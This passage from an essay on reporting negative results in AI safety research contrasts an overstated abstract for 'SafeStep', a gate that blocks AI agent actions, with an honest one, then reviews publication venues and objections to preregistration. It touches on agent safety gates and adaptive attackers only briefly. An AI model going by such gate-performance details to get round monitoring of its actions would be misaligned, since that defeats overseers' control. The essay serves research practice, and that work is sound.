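| It matches strong alternatives on email tasks. | On email tasks, SafeStep scored 42% and the random gate 40% (interval for the difference −8 to 12). This shows neither a gain nor equality. |
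| It also improves results on web tasks. | On web tasks, SafeStep scored 35%, compared with 33% for no gate and 47% for the random gate. It trails the random gate by 12 points (interval 2 to 22). |
| As expected, its strength comes from understanding context. | We predicted a lead over the random gate on all three kinds of task and found one only on command-line tasks. We suspect that SafeStep misreads long web pages, but we thought of this after seeing the results. |
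| SafeStep is ready for real-world use. | We recommend SafeStep only for command-line tasks like ours. For differences under about 14 points, our test had less than an 80% chance of detecting them. We did not test attackers who adapt to the gate. |

The accurate version still reports a success. SafeStep leads the random gate by 17 points on command-line tasks, which is strong evidence that it picks the right actions there. But blocking the same number of actions at random would have produced 6 of the 23 points in the original claim. The web result changes most, because SafeStep seems to help slightly compared with no gate but loses to the random gate, which shows that it blocks the wrong actions. Both the command-line lead and the web loss remain significant after correction for three tests.

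The accurate version is several times longer, which matters when a conference limits abstract length. An author who needs space could move the suspected cause and the ungated scores to the main text. The loss on web tasks should stay in the abstract because it would change a developer's decision.

### Where to publish

tairc argues that a researcher can sometimes report partial success in a short, searchable record instead of a full paper, if the record includes the tested claim, the version of the system, the method, the baseline and the uncertainty. If a later version fixes the problem, the record should stay up with an update.

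An informal post is the fastest way to publish such a record, but feedback varies widely in quality. The Alignment Journal notes that online forums often give deep expert review only to the most popular work. Posts can also fall behind the research. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an informal account of the scaffolding study, reports a gap of 16.2 points between open-ended and multiple-choice scores on the bias benchmark, while the October 2026 version of the paper reports 4.8. The post also calls the experiment behind that gap confirmatory, while the paper calls it exploratory. A dated correction at the top of the post would fix this, as Kantamneni and Engels did with their post on SAE probes.

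*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes a more formal channel, in which researchers would submit their plans to a database linked to a journal that guarantees publication whatever the results. The post also lists serious drawbacks. A badly run project that fails is almost no evidence against its method, so someone competent would have to review the entries, and that person's time might be better spent elsewhere. The database would also lack private work. If it left out dangerous topics, a novice could use the gaps to identify them.

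The post concludes that the database is probably not worth its cost. It suggests cheaper steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public support from well-known researchers. Registering a plan doesn't require a new database. Gringras used the Open Science Framework, a public website that serves many sciences. Registering there doesn't guarantee publication, though, and that guarantee is the part of the proposal that would most reduce the fear of rejection.

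MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on October 22 that *The Alignment Journal* was open for submissions. The journal pays its reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, and publishes a review summary with every paper. The plan is for a reviewer to write this summary and include the paper's weaknesses and caveats, so readers won't depend only on the authors' abstract.

The Alignment Journal's editors say they want more negative results, and the journal welcomes impossibility theorems, counterexamples and refutations of published results. But a paper's main claim has to remain significant without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The journal normally rejects benchmark papers without review, along with tests of attacks and defences that don't engage with theory. A report that one gate lost to a random gate on one benchmark would probably fall outside this scope. A general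 method for separating a gate's budget term from its selection term would have a better chance. Of the four papers listed as under review in late October, three present mathematical results and the fourth reviews the limitations of proposed ways to control superintelligent AI.

NeurIPS introduced a "Negative Results" category for its main programme in 2026. NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers to look for a result that contradicts a popular belief and changes how researchers approach an important question. A failed experiment isn't enough by itself, but the paper doesn't have to offer a solution. The SAE probing results might have qualified, because many researchers had expected SAEs to do better. A negative result that is mainly about how to test models may fit better in the separate track for evaluations and datasets, for which NeurIPS gives a paper on health AI as an example.

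Workshops are the easiest fit for most of the cases discussed here. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, which scheduled its seventh meeting for October 2026, invites papers on trivial baselines that work "suspiciously well". It also accepts papers showing that part of a published method contributes less than originally reported. Papers can be up to four pages long. The organisers planned to invite the researchers who reported the original positive results to joint discussions, which could reveal whether a failure came from the method or from how someone else used it. ICBINB ("I Can't Believe It's Not Better") invited negative results on aligning and evaluating language models for a 2026 workshop.

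The Alignment Journal's founders object that workshops filter quality poorly, cost a lot to attend and don't provide the formal publications that researchers need for their careers. The workshop on negative results in NLP does publish proceedings, and it also allows remote presentations.

### Objections to preregistration

Researchers can explore freely and preregister only the final comparison. Registering every idea would slow exploratory work, because someone studying a model's internals may try dozens of ideas in a week and learn most from the surprises. One page is enough to name the mechanism, its baselines, the measure, the margin and the number of cases. Anthropic's automated researchers did something even simpler by describing each training method before seeing its score. A registered plan can still be mistaken, as Gringras's first set of sycophancy questions was.

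A registered plan is also weaker evidence in AI than in medicine. Doctors can't know the outcome of a drug trial before treating the patients, but a team can test a detector in an afternoon and register the result as a prediction the next day. For quick experiments, a better safeguard is a held-out test, preferably on cases chosen by someone else. Preregistration is most useful for experiments that are too expensive to repeat, which are also the hardest to run secretly beforehand.

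The other objection is that if one journal required preregistration, researchers could send unregistered results to another journal or post them online. This is a good reason not to expect much from a requirement at a single journal, but a weaker reason not to offer preregistration as an option, since psychology journals publish Registered Reports alongside ordinary papers and readers can give the Registered Reports more weight. Funders and companies that commission safety tests have more influence than journals, because they can require a registered plan before they pay for the work. Most of the other practices don't depend on a particular venue. For example, any reviewer can ask how a random gate performed.
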